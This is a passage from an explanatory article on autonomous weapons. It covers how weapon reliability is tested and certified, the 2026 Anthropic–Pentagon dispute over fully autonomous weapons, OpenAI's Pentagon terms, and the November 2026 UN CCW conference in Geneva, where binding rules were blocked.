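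Making fewer mistakes than people on average isn't enough either. Suppose operators wrongly attack 2% of vehicles, with their mistakes spread across all kinds, while a weapon wrongly attacks only 1%, including every ambulance with a roof rack. Every copy of the weapon will attack such ambulances, despite its lower error rate. Testers would need to report results separately for the cases that matter most, and they may not know in advance which those are.

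Finally, testers can score a weapon's decisions only if they know the correct ones. They can check whether a truck was military, but they can't score in the same way whether the harm to civilians was excessive. That is the judgement the campaigners at Article 36 most want to leave to people.

Cummings and Article 36 would both keep people in charge of what to attack, but they differ over whether somebody has to judge each attack as it happens. Nobody can do so for an interceptor that has two seconds to launch, so certification is the main form of control available. Certifying a munition that searches for two hours can show that it recognises radars reliably, but not that the radar it finds will have no field hospital beside it. In both cases it would make sense to certify the crew along with the weapon, by testing whether they notice the machine's known errors.

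### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, one of them for fully autonomous weapons. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems weren't yet reliable enough to run them. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. This put him closer to Cummings than to campaigners who want a ban.

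The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies should determine how the armed forces use software, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. There is a good argument for this, since voters can't remove a company's executives and a commander needs to know that a tool will work when needed. But the Pentagon was asking for trust in policies it writes itself. When Anthropic refused to give way, Hegseth designated it a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company went to court.

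OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Its published terms forbid using its systems to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The terms refer to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which, as Horowitz points out, doesn't require a human in the loop, so the restriction may rule out very little.

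A supplier's refusal can serve as well-informed independent oversight, because the company knows its model's faults better than an outside auditor would. It is weak protection on its own, since the customer can turn to another supplier and a company that could lose a contract has a financial interest in the decision.

### The UN conference of November 2026

International rules would apply to governments regardless of their own policies. For more than ten years, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

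The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal then changed:

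| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument" that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

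A protocol binds the states that join it, but an instrument could be a non-binding declaration. Delegates told one another that the Russian team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The final text gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Jurist reports that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The members would then have to agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block a binding protocol in 2028.

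The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia said the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Farge (2026) in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Russia is partly right, since attacking civilians with any weapon is already illegal. But existing law doesn't specify how long a munition may search after someone last checked the area, or what an operator must know before approving a target. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote the law without automated targeting in mind.

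Those supporters are a large majority of the members. The 98 states counted in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, include some that are merely open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and the UN's head of disarmament both presented the result as an achievement. Farge quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

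The Red Cross had asked for much more. In June its international committee, the ICRC (2026), called on states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. In August it joined the UN in a further appeal, warning that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

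According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross want a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the operator can't predict, and those that target people. The forty-drone swarm under its open order could fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the commander can't foresee where its strikes will land. A Harpy targets radars rather than people, so a ban would cover it only if its users couldn't foresee what it would hit. Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed that autonomous weapons that aren't banned should have limits on targets, area and duration, and required human supervision. A commander could check those limits before launch, which makes them easier to apply than "meaningful human control".

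States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, so that no single country could veto it. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia nor the United States joined either treaty. Both treaties still made the weapons harder to defend politically, and most of the world's countries gave up anti-personnel mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. If Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, members near the Russian border would face the same pressure to leave.
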